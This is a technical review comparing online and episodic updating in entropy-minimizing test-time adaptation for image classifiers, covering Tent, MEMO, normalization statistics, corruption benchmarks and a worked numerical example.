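# Online versus episodic updating in entropy-minimizing test-time adaptation

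## What is updated at test time, and when the updates are discarded

Test-time adaptation methods adjust a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, guided only by the unlabeled data it receives. They exist because classifiers lose accuracy when the data they receive differ from their training data, a condition called distribution shift. For example, *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labels 76.1% of test photographs on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes, but only about 18% when heavy noise, blur or weather effects are added to the same photographs.

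Nearly all work on the subject concerns covariate shift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, that leaves the relation between input and label, $p(y|x)$, unchanged. For example, fog changes how a car looks but not its label.

One popular approach updates a small set of the model's parameters to make its predictions on new data more confident. After each update, the practitioner must decide whether to run the next batch of images through the updated model or the original.

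### Statistics and affine parameters

A deep network turns an image into many channels of numbers, layer by layer, and normalization layers keep those channels on a common scale. In batch normalization, the most common kind, the layer transforms each channel $x$ as follows:

$$y = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, called the normalization statistics, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are the affine parameters.

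The statistics are averages over the $m$ values a channel takes in a batch, $\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i$ and $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2$, so one forward pass (one run of the batch from input to prediction) is enough to compute them. No such average gives $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so changing them requires choosing a loss and following its gradient.

During training, a batch normalization layer uses each batch's own statistics and keeps a running average of them, which it normally applies at test time. As *Calibration-free online test-time adaptation for electroencephalography motor imagery decoding* (2023) points out, using the stored average makes the model's decisions deterministic but can cause problems under distribution shift, because the stored statistics describe the training data. The remedy that takes the least computation is to recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on each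 test batch and change nothing else. This is the statistics-only baseline, which papers also call AdaBN, BN-adapt or test-time normalization.

### Tent, step by step

The method that added a gradient to this remedy is Tent, short for test entropy, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, introduced. Its loss is the Shannon entropy of the predicted class probabilities, averaged over the $n$ images of a batch:

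$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p_c(x_i)\,\log p_c(x_i)$$

With ten classes, a prediction that spreads its probability evenly has entropy $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A prediction that puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others has entropy of about 0.50. Entropy is computed without the label, so a confident wrong prediction has the same entropy as an equally confident correct one.

The case for minimizing entropy anyway is empirical. On corrupted images, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and that entropy rose with the strength of the corruption. But the change in entropy after adaptation correlated only weakly with the change in the true loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

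The procedure runs like this:

1. Freeze all of the source model's parameters except $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalization layers, and delete the stored training statistics.
2. Run a test batch forward. Each normalization layer in turn computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the values that reach it.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Compute the entropy loss and its gradient with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
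5. Take one optimizer step, then return to step 2 with the next batch.

On ImageNet the paper used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.00025 and batches of 64. On the smaller datasets it used the Adam optimizer with a rate of 0.001 and batches of 128.

Tent updates only the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$, less than 1% of the total, for stability as well as efficiency. When Wang and colleagues let the gradient change the whole network, the result never beat the source model. The entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the class that already leads. Tent guards against this by sharing the affine parameters across all the images in a batch, so a change has to lower entropy across many images at once.

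Later methods mostly kept this choice of parameters. In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) note that these methods added sample selection or regularization but did not examine the form of the update. They object that per-channel scaling cannot correct a shift that changes the correlations between channels. Many of the newer experiments use vision transformers, whose layer normalization computes statistics separately for each input during both training and testing. These networks store no normalization statistics from training, so their statistics-only baseline is the source model itself.

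### Four rules for the same update

Let $\phi$ be all the affine parameters, $\phi_0$ their values in the source model, $s$ the optimizer's internal state, and $s_0$ its initial value. Let $A(\phi, s; B)$ be the parameters and optimizer state after $K$ gradient steps on batch $B$, starting from $\phi$ and $s$, where $K$ is usually 1. The policies differ in the inputs they pass to $A$.

| Policy | Rule for batch $B_t$ | Batches that shape $\phi_t$ |
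|---|---|---|
| Online | $(\phi_t, s_t) = A(\phi_{t-1}, s_{t-1}; B_t)$ | $B_1$ to $B_t$ |
| Episodic | $(\phi_t, s_t) = A(\phi_0, s_0; B_t)$ | $B_t$ alone |
| Periodic reset | the episodic rule if $t-1$ is a multiple of $T$, otherwise the online rule | those since the last reset, at most $T$ |
| Offline | the online rule over the whole test set, once or several times, then a separate round of predictions with the final $\phi$ | all, including later ones |

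Periodic reset restores the source model every $T$ steps. It is the same as episodic updating when $T = 1$ and as online updating when $T$ is longer than the stream. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses $T = 1{,}000$, which is every 64,000 images at its batch size of 64. A triggered reset restores the source model in response to a monitored signal instead of at a fixed interval.

Offline use requires the full test set before it gives final answers, so it cannot be used on a live stream. It still matters because published figures include both online and offline results. Tent's error on corrupted ImageNet images was 44.0% online and 42.3% offline, and the paper's often-cited 14.3% error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is an offline result.

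The optimizer state $s$ is easy to forget when resetting. Gradient descent with momentum moves the parameters along a velocity, $v_{t+1} = m\,v_t + g_{t+1}$, where $g$ is the gradient and $m$ is often 0.9. If a program restores $\phi_0$ but not $v$, its next step still weights the previous batch's gradient at 0.9 and that of ten steps ago at about 0.35, so a supposedly episodic run carries information from batch to batch. Adam has the same problem because it keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Clarification on re-initializing optimizer in every epoch* explains. PyTorch, the software library in which most of these methods run, stores optimizer state separately from the model's weights, according to another thread, *Keep the momentum in weights file*, so reloading the weights does not reset the optimizer. *tent.py*, a public copy of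 Tent's program, reloads both.

Tent's normalization statistics need no reset because they are recomputed from each test batch. This holds only when the statistics come entirely from the current batch. The electroencephalography paper blends the stored mean with the mean of a buffer of recent test samples, $\mu = (1-\alpha)\mu_s + \alpha\,\mathrm{E}[x]$, and in such a scheme a full reset must also empty the buffer.

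### The floor for comparison

If two policies receive the same batch and source model, their predictions can differ only because of $\phi$. Statistics in deeper layers may differ too, but only because the affine parameters in earlier layers do. Keeping $\phi$ at $\phi_0$ throughout gives the statistics-only baseline, which is the right minimum standard for judging any policy on a network with batch normalization. If we compare Tent only with the source model, we attribute gains to the gradient that come from the statistics.

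The share of the accuracy gain that comes from gradient updates varies by dataset. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption severity. Accuracy was 56.49% for the source model, 79.56% with recomputed statistics and 81.42% with Tent. The statistics account for 23.1 of the 24.9 points gained, and the gradient for less than two. On ImageNet images at the same severity, Sreeram and colleagues measured 18.2% for the source model, 31.7% with recomputed statistics and 42.9% with Tent, so the gradient contributed 11.2 points, nearly half of the gain. One plausible reason is the longer stream, which allowed about 780 updates per corruption, against 50 in the CIFAR-10 test. The models and learning rates also differed.

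Recomputing the normalization statistics without taking gradient steps can also lower accuracy below the source model's. For defocus blur on ImageNet, Sreeram and colleagues found accuracies of 17.9% for the source model, 15.1% with recomputed statistics and 27.7% with Tent. A comparison of update policies therefore needs both baselines. If a method beats the source model but scores below the statistics-only baseline, its gradient steps are lowering accuracy.

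### Predict first or update first

By default, Tent outputs its predictions for a batch before it updates on that batch. In symbols, $\hat{y}_t = f(B_t; \phi_{t-1})$, where $f$ is the network with statistics taken from $B_t$. Each update therefore affects predictions only on later batches. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) defines the online problem with the same order, in which the model predicts with its current parameters and then adapts for future inputs. This order is practical because predictions are available before the gradient is computed. Sreeram and colleagues found that, on one graphics card, Tent added 1.2 milliseconds before the prediction and 56.1 milliseconds after it.

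If the program predicts before it updates and resets after every batch, the updates never affect its predictions. It restores $\phi_0$ before $B_t$ arrives, predicts $f(B_t; \phi_0)$, computes a gradient step, and discards that step before predicting on the next batch. The predictions are therefore the same as those of the statistics-only baseline but require more computation.

The program in *tent.py* has an episodic switch and a default step count of one. Each iteration of its loop returns the outputs computed before that iteration's update, so with $K$ steps the predictions reflect only $K-1$ updates. Anyone who turns the switch on and leaves the step count at one will conclude that episodic Tent gains nothing over recomputed statistics, and may attribute this to episodic updating when it results from the order of operations in the loop.

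Episodic updating requires predicting with the updated parameters, $\hat{y}_t = f(B_t; \phi_t)$, so each batch needs a forward pass, a backward pass, an optimizer step, and a second forward pass. Online updating can use this order too. A fair comparison uses the same order for both policies, because otherwise the difference between them combines the benefit of keeping earlier updates with the benefit of adapting to the current batch before predicting on it.

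Updating on a single input has a further problem, because entropy has a trivial minimum. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues accepted that their loss needs a batch rather than a single point, but they adapted episodically to single street scenes in semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. This probably worked because one image supplies thousands of predictions that share the same parameters. For ordinary classification, *MEMO* (2021) builds a batch from one image by making altered copies, and minimizes the entropy of the average prediction over them. However, it changes all of the model's parameters, so its results do not isolate the effect of resetting $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

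### The corruption benchmarks and their resets

Most evidence on these policies comes from three datasets that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built by corrupting existing test images. CIFAR-10-C starts from 10,000 small images in ten classes, CIFAR-100-C from 10,000 in a hundred classes, and ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The standard test applies 15 types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted copies of each test set. Four more types are meant for tuning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, count all 19 types, for a total of 950,000 images in each CIFAR set and 4.75 million in ImageNet-C.

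The plainest metric is the error rate, the share of images that the model labels wrongly, averaged over corruptions. ImageNet-C also has its own measure, mean corruption error (mCE), which divides by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

In this formula, $E_{c,s}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. An mCE of 60% means the model makes roughly 60% as many errors as AlexNet, and does not directly measure how many images it got wrong. Press and colleagues consider the AlexNet baseline less relevant today. Plain error rates are not always comparable either, because they can cover different severities. Tent's 44.0% error on ImageNet-C is an average over all five severities, whereas the 42.9% accuracy (57.1% error) that Sreeram and colleagues report covers only the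 highest.

The usual protocol also resets the model, although it is called "online". As Press and colleagues describe it, experimenters adapt to each of the 75 copies separately, starting each time from the source model. Guha Majumdar and Saha likewise load a fresh copy of the source model for every condition. Updates carry over within one corruption, and the experimenter discards them when the corruption changes. In the notation above, this is a periodic reset at every change of shift, with $T = 50$ for CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200, or about 780 for ImageNet-C in batches of 64.

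Discarding updates at the boundary between corruptions requires knowing where that boundary is. Experimenters know because each corruption has its own file, but nothing marks the boundary for a car's camera when rain turns to snow. Maharana and colleagues therefore define the continual version of the problem with unknown boundaries and no reset. In that setting, plain Tent can collapse and end up less accurate than the source model.

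Papers use the word "episodic" for different protocols, which makes it harder to tell which one was used. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) lists the lack of consistent settings among the obstacles to assessing these methods, and this is a good example. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023), "episodic" means a reset after every batch. Sreeram and colleagues use it for a reset between corruptions, so their "episodic" figures for Tent are, by the definitions above, results for online updating on a stationary shift.

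## The case for carrying updates forward

The argument for online updating is that a single shift affects many inputs in a similar way. An hour of fog, for example, lowers the contrast of every image a car's camera takes during that time, so an adjustment that helps with one image should also help with the next. One small gradient step on one batch captures little of this shared effect, but many steps capture more if each starts where the last one ended. A model that resets to $\phi_0$ after every batch can't use its adjustments to earlier foggy images on later ones.

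*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for a related method with a different loss. The method rotates each test image by a multiple of 90 degrees and adjusts the network's earlier layers to predict the angle, which requires no class label. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on an image, predicts its class and discards the changes. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, so that later predictions can use the "distributional information" in earlier inputs.

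On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the online version's accuracy had clearly risen after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000. Its accuracy on uncorrupted images showed no visible trend. We would expect this if the updates were accumulating information about a shift, since uncorrupted images contain no shift to learn. The result supports carrying updates forward through a stream, but it isn't evidence for using entropy as the loss.

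Sun and colleagues even count forgetting as an advantage. They compared the online version with a method that trains on the labeled source data and the whole unlabeled test set together. The online version used only the test images that had already arrived, yet it made fewer errors on 13 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Their explanation is that the other method must find features that suit both the training and the test data, while the online version can forget features that are useful only for the training data. Forgetting is an advantage only as long as the training conditions do not return.

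Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, put the argument in Bayesian form. Let $B_{1:t}$ be the batches up to time $t$, $L$ the entropy loss and $\lambda$ a weight. Then

$$p(\phi_t \mid B_{1:t}) \propto e^{-\lambda L(B_t,\,\phi_t)}\; p(\phi_t \mid B_{1:t-1})$$

The second factor contains everything the earlier batches contributed. Episodic updating replaces it with a prior centered on the source model. The framework also allows a compromise in which each batch's expected starting point is $\rho\,\phi_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\phi_0$. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives an online start, and $\rho = 0$ gives an episodic one.

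In ordinary Bayesian inference, more data from the same source usually brings the estimate closer to the truth. This reasoning applies less well to entropy minimization, because entropy is computed from the model's own predictions and changes as the model changes. Corrales and Ríos Insua therefore warn that good performance over the whole stream is "not guaranteed".

### A worked example

A model with one feature $z$ and two classes is enough to show the accumulation. It assigns the positive class the probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\gamma z + \beta)$, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ at the start. The normalization statistics stay fixed to isolate the gradient's effect, since recomputing the mean would already remove any offset common to the whole batch. The batch's four inputs have features 3, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

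Write $\eta = \gamma z + \beta$ for the logit, whose sign decides the class. The entropy of one prediction is $H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = -\eta$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\eta$ is $p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta} = -\eta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma} = -\eta\,p(1-p)\,z$$

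Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, so each input pushes $\beta$ toward that input's predicted class by an amount proportional to $\eta\,p(1-p)$. For the four inputs these amounts are 0.136, 0.213, 0.185 and −0.025. The last is small because the push vanishes at a logit of zero. The push also vanishes at very large logits, so the input at 3 has less effect than those at 1.2 and 0.9. The average is 0.127, so the first step moves $\beta$ to 0.0127. The same calculation for $\gamma$ gives an average of 0.208 and a new value of 1.0208.

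No label changes. The logit of the input at −0.1 has moved only from −0.100 to −0.089. If batches like this keep arriving and the model keeps its updates, the parameters develop as follows:

| Steps taken | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Feature value at the class boundary, $-\beta/\gamma$ | Logit of the input at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 1.021 | 0.013 | −0.012 | −0.089 |
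| 5 | 1.101 | 0.064 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| 9 | 1.177 | 0.117 | −0.099 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 1.195 | 0.130 | −0.109 | +0.010 |

At the tenth step, the input at −0.1 changes class. With one step per batch and a reset after each, its logit would be −0.089 every time, however long the stream lasted. A single step could change the label only with a learning rate of about 0.94, more than nine times the rate used here. Ten steps on one batch would also change the label, and in this example would give the same parameters, because every batch is identical. In a real stream, the advantage of ten batches over ten steps on one is that the batches contain different images, so their individual peculiarities partly cancel while the effect of the shift remains.

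The loss does not determine whether the new label is right. Suppose fog lowers the feature by 0.105 in every image. Without fog, the last input would have been at 0.005, on the positive side, so moving the boundary to −0.109 corrects an error the fog caused. If instead there is no offset and the input belongs to the negative class, the same ten steps turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In both cases the average entropy falls from 0.506 to 0.452, and the gradients are identical at every step.

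### How many batches recovery takes

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes the idea that one gradient step extracts little from a batch. Their baseline is online updating in Tent's default order, with one gradient step per batch on an unlabeled loss. They ask how many batches must pass after a shift before the model's excess error stays below a target $\epsilon$ with high probability. They measure the excess against the best parameters that the unlabeled loss could find near the source model, so it can be zero even when many predictions are wrong.

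When the unlabeled loss is well aligned with the true one, the answer is, up to a logarithmic factor,

$$\tau \sim \frac{C}{n\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}$$

Here $n$ is the batch size and $C$ grows with the correlation between successive inputs. The alignment $\alpha$ measures how much a step that lowers the unlabeled loss also lowers the true loss. Halving the target error doubles the number of batches needed, and halving the alignment quadruples it. Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for any method that receives only noisy gradients of the unlabeled loss, so a better update rule could not shorten recovery by much.

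Under a stationary shift, an episodic learner that takes one step per batch and then resets is equally likely to meet the target on each batch. If the bound is greater than one batch, the episodic learner never recovers, while an online learner eventually does.

The proof assumes that the unlabeled loss is strongly convex near the source model, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Entropy violates this assumption in the worked example, where it has no lowest point because multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by any number above one makes every prediction more confident. The theorem therefore describes the early stage of adaptation, when updates still improve the model, and cannot be used to decide when to stop. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that prolonged entropy minimization can reverse early gains.

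### Tent's results online and offline

Tent's results on ImageNet-C fit the argument. Wang and colleagues measured an error of 49.9% with recomputed normalization statistics alone, 44.0% with online updates, and 42.3% with offline updates. Tent predicts on each batch before updating on it, so a reset after every batch would have left the error at 49.9%. All of the 5.9-point online gain therefore comes from updates on earlier batches. The argument also plausibly explains the further 1.7-point gain offline, because the online average includes early predictions made with nearly unchanged parameters, while offline predictions all use the final parameters.

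The same paper gives a longer series for a model trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The source model's error was 18.2%, and recomputing the statistics lowered it to 15.7%. Online Tent reached 12.5% after one pass over the 10,000 test images and 8.4% after ten. Offline error was 10.0% after one pass, 8.2% after ten and 6.5% after a hundred. One pass in batches of 128 allows about 78 updates, so the model still had much to learn from the test images when the first pass ended. The gap between online and offline error shrank from 2.5 points to 0.2 between one pass and ten, as expected if most of the gap comes from early predictions.

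Ten passes over the same data differ from a stream, though, because from the second pass on, the model predicts on images it has already used for updates. It might have fitted those particular images instead of the shift. Wang and colleagues tested this by adapting on the training portion of the target data and measuring error on the test portion. Error fell from 37.3% to 34.2% on CIFAR-100-C and from 8.2% to 6.5% on the digits.

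The training portions are five or six times larger than the test portions. When Wang and colleagues cut them to the same size, the errors differed by less than 0.1%, so parameters fitted to other images worked as well as parameters fitted to the test images. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for carrying updates forward, because online updating always uses parameters fitted to earlier images on later ones. Adapting on the full training portions worked better still, but this could be due to the extra images or to the extra gradient steps that come with them.

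A newer experiment is suggestive but harder to interpret. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent without resets on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C images covering six corruptions, presented in blocks. Gaussian noise came first and returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, and accuracy on it rose from 74.37% to 76.37%. Recomputing the normalization statistics alone gave 72.46% both times.

Some useful adaptation evidently lasted through the intervening blocks. But the first block began from the source model, so part of the gain may only reflect a slow start. The identical statistics-only figures also suggest that the same images were reused. Motion blur, which came second and so started from a model that had already been updated for one block, improved by just 0.15 points on its return.

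### What the stream must be like

Accumulating updates helps only if the shift lasts. Sun and colleagues proposed their online version for streams whose shift stays the same or changes smoothly. They tested smooth change by gradually increasing the noise in CIFAR-10 images from the lowest severity to the highest. The online version made fewer errors than both the fixed model and the version that resets, presumably because a gradual change in noise, unlike an abrupt one, requires only gradual changes in the parameters.

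The batches must also mix the classes. In the worked example, three of the four inputs favor the positive class, and that majority moves the boundary. If each batch also contained the mirror images of these inputs, at −3, −1.2, −0.9 and 0.1, the pushes on $\beta$ would cancel and leave it at zero. $\gamma$ would grow, but no label would change. A long run of one class, by contrast, moves the boundary just as a shift would, because the entropy loss does not distinguish the two.

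Successive inputs that resemble each other also carry less information. In Zhou and colleagues' model, correlation that decays by a factor of four per batch gives $C = 5$, so a batch of 64 carries as much information as about 13 independent images. In their experiments with ordinary streams, the measured alignment was positive on all three corruption benchmarks, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each. Alignment turned negative and Tent collapsed when the streams were strongly correlated.

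Finally, most of the confident predictions must be right. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) states the usual motivation, that many shifts lower the model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. If this held for every input, adaptation could not improve accuracy, because sharpening a prediction does not change its label. The gain has to come from a minority of inputs whose predicted class the shift changed, and which updates from the majority move back across the boundary, like the input at −0.1.

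When most of the model's predictions are wrong, the updates pull it in the wrong direction. A model trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN mislabels 71.3% of the images, and Wang and colleagues found that Tent raised this to 79.8%. The updates may also have nothing to repair. Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which other researchers made by repeating the original data collection, even though the source models make more errors on them than on the original test sets. Guha Majumdar and Saha found Tent slightly harmful in 6 of 75 conditions, and all 6 were mild corruptions on which the source model was already accurate. At the lowest severity of the brightness corruption, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, of which recomputed statistics alone accounted for 0.79.

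### How recent work defends online use

In their 2026 survey, Maharana and colleagues give four practical reasons for what they call the "dire need" for online adaptation. Storing test images may violate privacy rules. Predictions have to be immediate, since a car at 60 miles per hour travels nearly 30 meters during a one-second delay. Conditions keep changing, so repeated passes over old data can do harm. Small devices also lack the memory and computing power for long optimization.

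These are good reasons to process each batch once instead of adapting offline, but they are much weaker reasons to avoid resets. An episodic method can also see each batch only once and then delete it, storing only the source parameters. Of the four reasons, only the need to limit computation clearly favors keeping updates, because carrying them forward spreads the work over many batches, while an episodic method has to do all of it on the current one.

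A more direct defense is that a reset discards something valuable. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists "catastrophic loss of knowledge" among the faults of existing resets, although it proposes improving resets rather than abolishing them.

Most recent methods try to make carried updates safer by choosing which inputs may contribute to them. Jung and colleagues compared several methods on a vision transformer, using ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Accuracy was 31.6% without adaptation, 51.2% with Tent, and 61.7% with EATA, which skips uncertain or redundant inputs and penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the training data. DeYO, which also checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape, reached 63.8%, and adding Jung and colleagues' proposed cross-channel correction raised that to 65.6%. The transformer does not use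 batch statistics, so none of these gains can come from them. Selection made a large difference on frost, where Tent lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 21.2% while EATA raised it to 61.0%.

A filter meant to reduce the risk of carrying updates forward can also remove the benefit. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, EATA scored only 0.13 points above recomputed statistics at the highest severity, and 1.7 points below plain Tent. The likely cause is that their version skips any input whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier ones. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so the filter rejects nearly everything. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the similarity is about 0.03, so confident predictions pass.

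## The case for starting afresh on every batch or input

Episodic updating treats each batch or input as a separate problem. For a single input $x_i$, this means

$$(\phi_i, s_i) = A(\phi_0, s_0; x_i), \qquad \hat{y}_i = f(x_i; \phi_i)$$

No other input appears in either expression, and the arguments for resets all follow from this.

The most common argument for resetting is that a bad update can harm only the prediction it was meant to improve, not later ones. In the worked example, ten accumulated updates could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but a single step followed by a reset never changed the label. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this reason for restoring a model's initial weights before every question. Its method retrains the whole model on the model's own consensus answers, three times per question. Without resets, a long stream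 of these updates could erase what the model knows about rare kinds of input as it adapts to common ones.

An episodic model's predictions do not depend on earlier users' inputs. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the reset as "preventing information leakage across test samples". If two hospitals submit the same scan to the model, they get the same answer, even if one submits it after a thousand scans from a faulty machine.

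Episodic updating makes results easy to reproduce. To repeat an online model's answer to its millionth input, an engineer needs either a saved copy of the parameters from that moment or all 999,999 earlier inputs in their original order. To repeat an episodic model's answer, the engineer needs only the source model, the input and the random seed. Episodic models can also process inputs in any order, or on several machines at once.

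Finally, episodic updating on single inputs assumes nothing about the stream, so it doesn't need the shift to last or the classes to be mixed. This is the main argument of *MEMO*, by Marvin Zhang, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn. *MEMO* proposes a method meant to replace ordinary prediction in any system, so it has to work when it receives one input, must answer at once, and cannot count on seeing another.

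These properties are weaker when the model adapts to a batch rather than a single input. The order of the batches still does not matter, but each prediction depends on the other inputs in its batch, through the loss and, in networks with batch normalization, through the normalization statistics. Regrouping the same inputs can therefore change the predictions.

### Why plain entropy fails on one input

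The difficulty is getting enough information out of a single input. As Tent's designers pointed out, one prediction's entropy has a trivial minimum, and the two-class model from the worked example shows what this does to an update. Take one gradient step with learning rate $r$ on one input with feature $z$ and logit $\eta$. The step raises $\beta$ by $r\,\eta\,p(1-p)$ and $\gamma$ by that amount times $z$, so the new logit is

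$$\eta' = \eta\,\big[1 + r\,p(1-p)(1+z^2)\big]$$

The bracket is always greater than one, so the logit moves away from zero and never changes sign. When the model adapts only to the input at −0.1, that input's logit goes from −0.100 to −0.103. When it adapts to the batch of four, the logit goes to −0.089, because the other inputs move the shared parameters in the opposite direction.

With more than two classes, a gradient step directly on the logits raises the largest logit the most, so the label again stays the same. A deep network's affine parameters affect the logits less directly, so a step on them sometimes changes the label. But the entropy of a single prediction gives no reason to expect the new label to be better.

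Zhang and colleagues ran Tent on one image at a time, resetting the model after each, and found that it improved only slightly on a baseline that adjusts just the normalization statistics. Because statistics from a single image are noisy, the baseline gives them a weight of 1/17 and the stored training statistics the rest. On ImageNet-C, this baseline lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, and adding the entropy step lowered it only to 70.4%. For RVT*-small, a vision transformer built for robustness, the step lowered mCE from 48.0% to 47.9%.

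Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, found even less effect on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Episodic Tent on single images reached 24.53% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.54% without adaptation. The difference was no larger on the two CIFAR benchmarks. The transformer they used has no batch statistics to recompute either, so only the entropy update could have raised the score.

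### MEMO, step by step

MEMO is short for "marginal entropy minimization with one test point". It gets a more useful signal from one image by comparing the model's predictions on several altered copies of it. A slightly rotated dog is still a dog, so the predictions ought to agree. The procedure runs like this:

1. Start from the source model.
2. Make $B$ altered copies of the image, $\tilde{x}_1$ to $\tilde{x}_B$. Zhang and colleagues used AugMix, which blends simple random operations such as rotation and shearing, and deliberately leaves out operations that resemble the benchmark corruptions. They made 32 copies for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.
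3. Run the copies forward and average the predicted probabilities, $\bar{p} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i p(\tilde{x}_i)$.
4. Compute the entropy of this average, $H(\bar{p})$, and its gradient.
5. Take one gradient step on all of the model's parameters.
6. Predict the label of the original, unaltered image with the updated model.
7. Restore the source model before the next image.

If the network has batch normalization, MEMO also blends in the image's own statistics with the weight of 1/17 described above.

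Step 5 is the largest difference from Tent, which changes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. MEMO can change every weight because each change lasts for only one prediction. Without resets, it tended to end up giving every image the same label.

### Marginal and conditional entropy

The entropy of the average prediction, $H(\bar{p})$, is the marginal entropy. Tent's loss on the same copies would be the average of their separate entropies, $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i H(p(\tilde{x}_i))$, which is the conditional entropy. The two differ when the model's predictions differ across copies. Suppose the model classifies two copies of a picture as cat or dog, and gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on one copy and 0.01 on the other. The conditional entropy is 0.056, which is low because each prediction is confident. The average prediction gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the marginal entropy is $\ln 2 \approx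 0.693$, the highest possible value for two classes.

A milder disagreement shows how this affects the update. Let the probabilities of "cat" be 0.4 on the first copy and 0.9 on the second. The average is 0.65, the conditional entropy is 0.499 and the marginal entropy is 0.647. The gap of 0.148 measures how much the copies disagree. For copy $i$ with logit $\eta_i$ and probability $p_i$, gradient descent pushes the logit by an amount proportional to

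$$\text{conditional: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_i\,p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \text{marginal: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}\;p_i(1-p_i)$$

| | First copy (0.4) | Second copy (0.9) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from conditional entropy | −0.049 | +0.099 | +0.050 |
| Push from marginal entropy | +0.074 | +0.028 | +0.102 |

Minimizing conditional entropy pushes the prediction for the first copy further toward "dog", the class it already favors, whereas minimizing marginal entropy pushes the predictions for both copies toward "cat", the class with the highest average probability. MEMO can therefore correct a label using a single image, provided the model recognizes the object in enough of the altered copies.

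The last column matters because the copies share the model's parameters. If the only adjustable parameter were a shared shift $\beta$, the sum would determine how $\beta$ moved, and conditional entropy would also move both copies toward "cat", about half as fast. So we should expect the two losses to differ less in practice than their definitions suggest.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They replaced MEMO's loss and kept the rest of the procedure. They also tried a pairwise cross-entropy, which is meant to encourage agreement between the copies but not confidence.

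| Test set and model | Source model | Marginal (MEMO) | Conditional | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26, error | 22.5% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10.1, ResNet-26, error | 18.4% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet-C, RVT*-small, mCE | 49.4% | 40.6% | 41.2% | not tested |
| ImageNet-R, RVT*-small, error | 52.3% | 43.8% | 44.2% | not tested |

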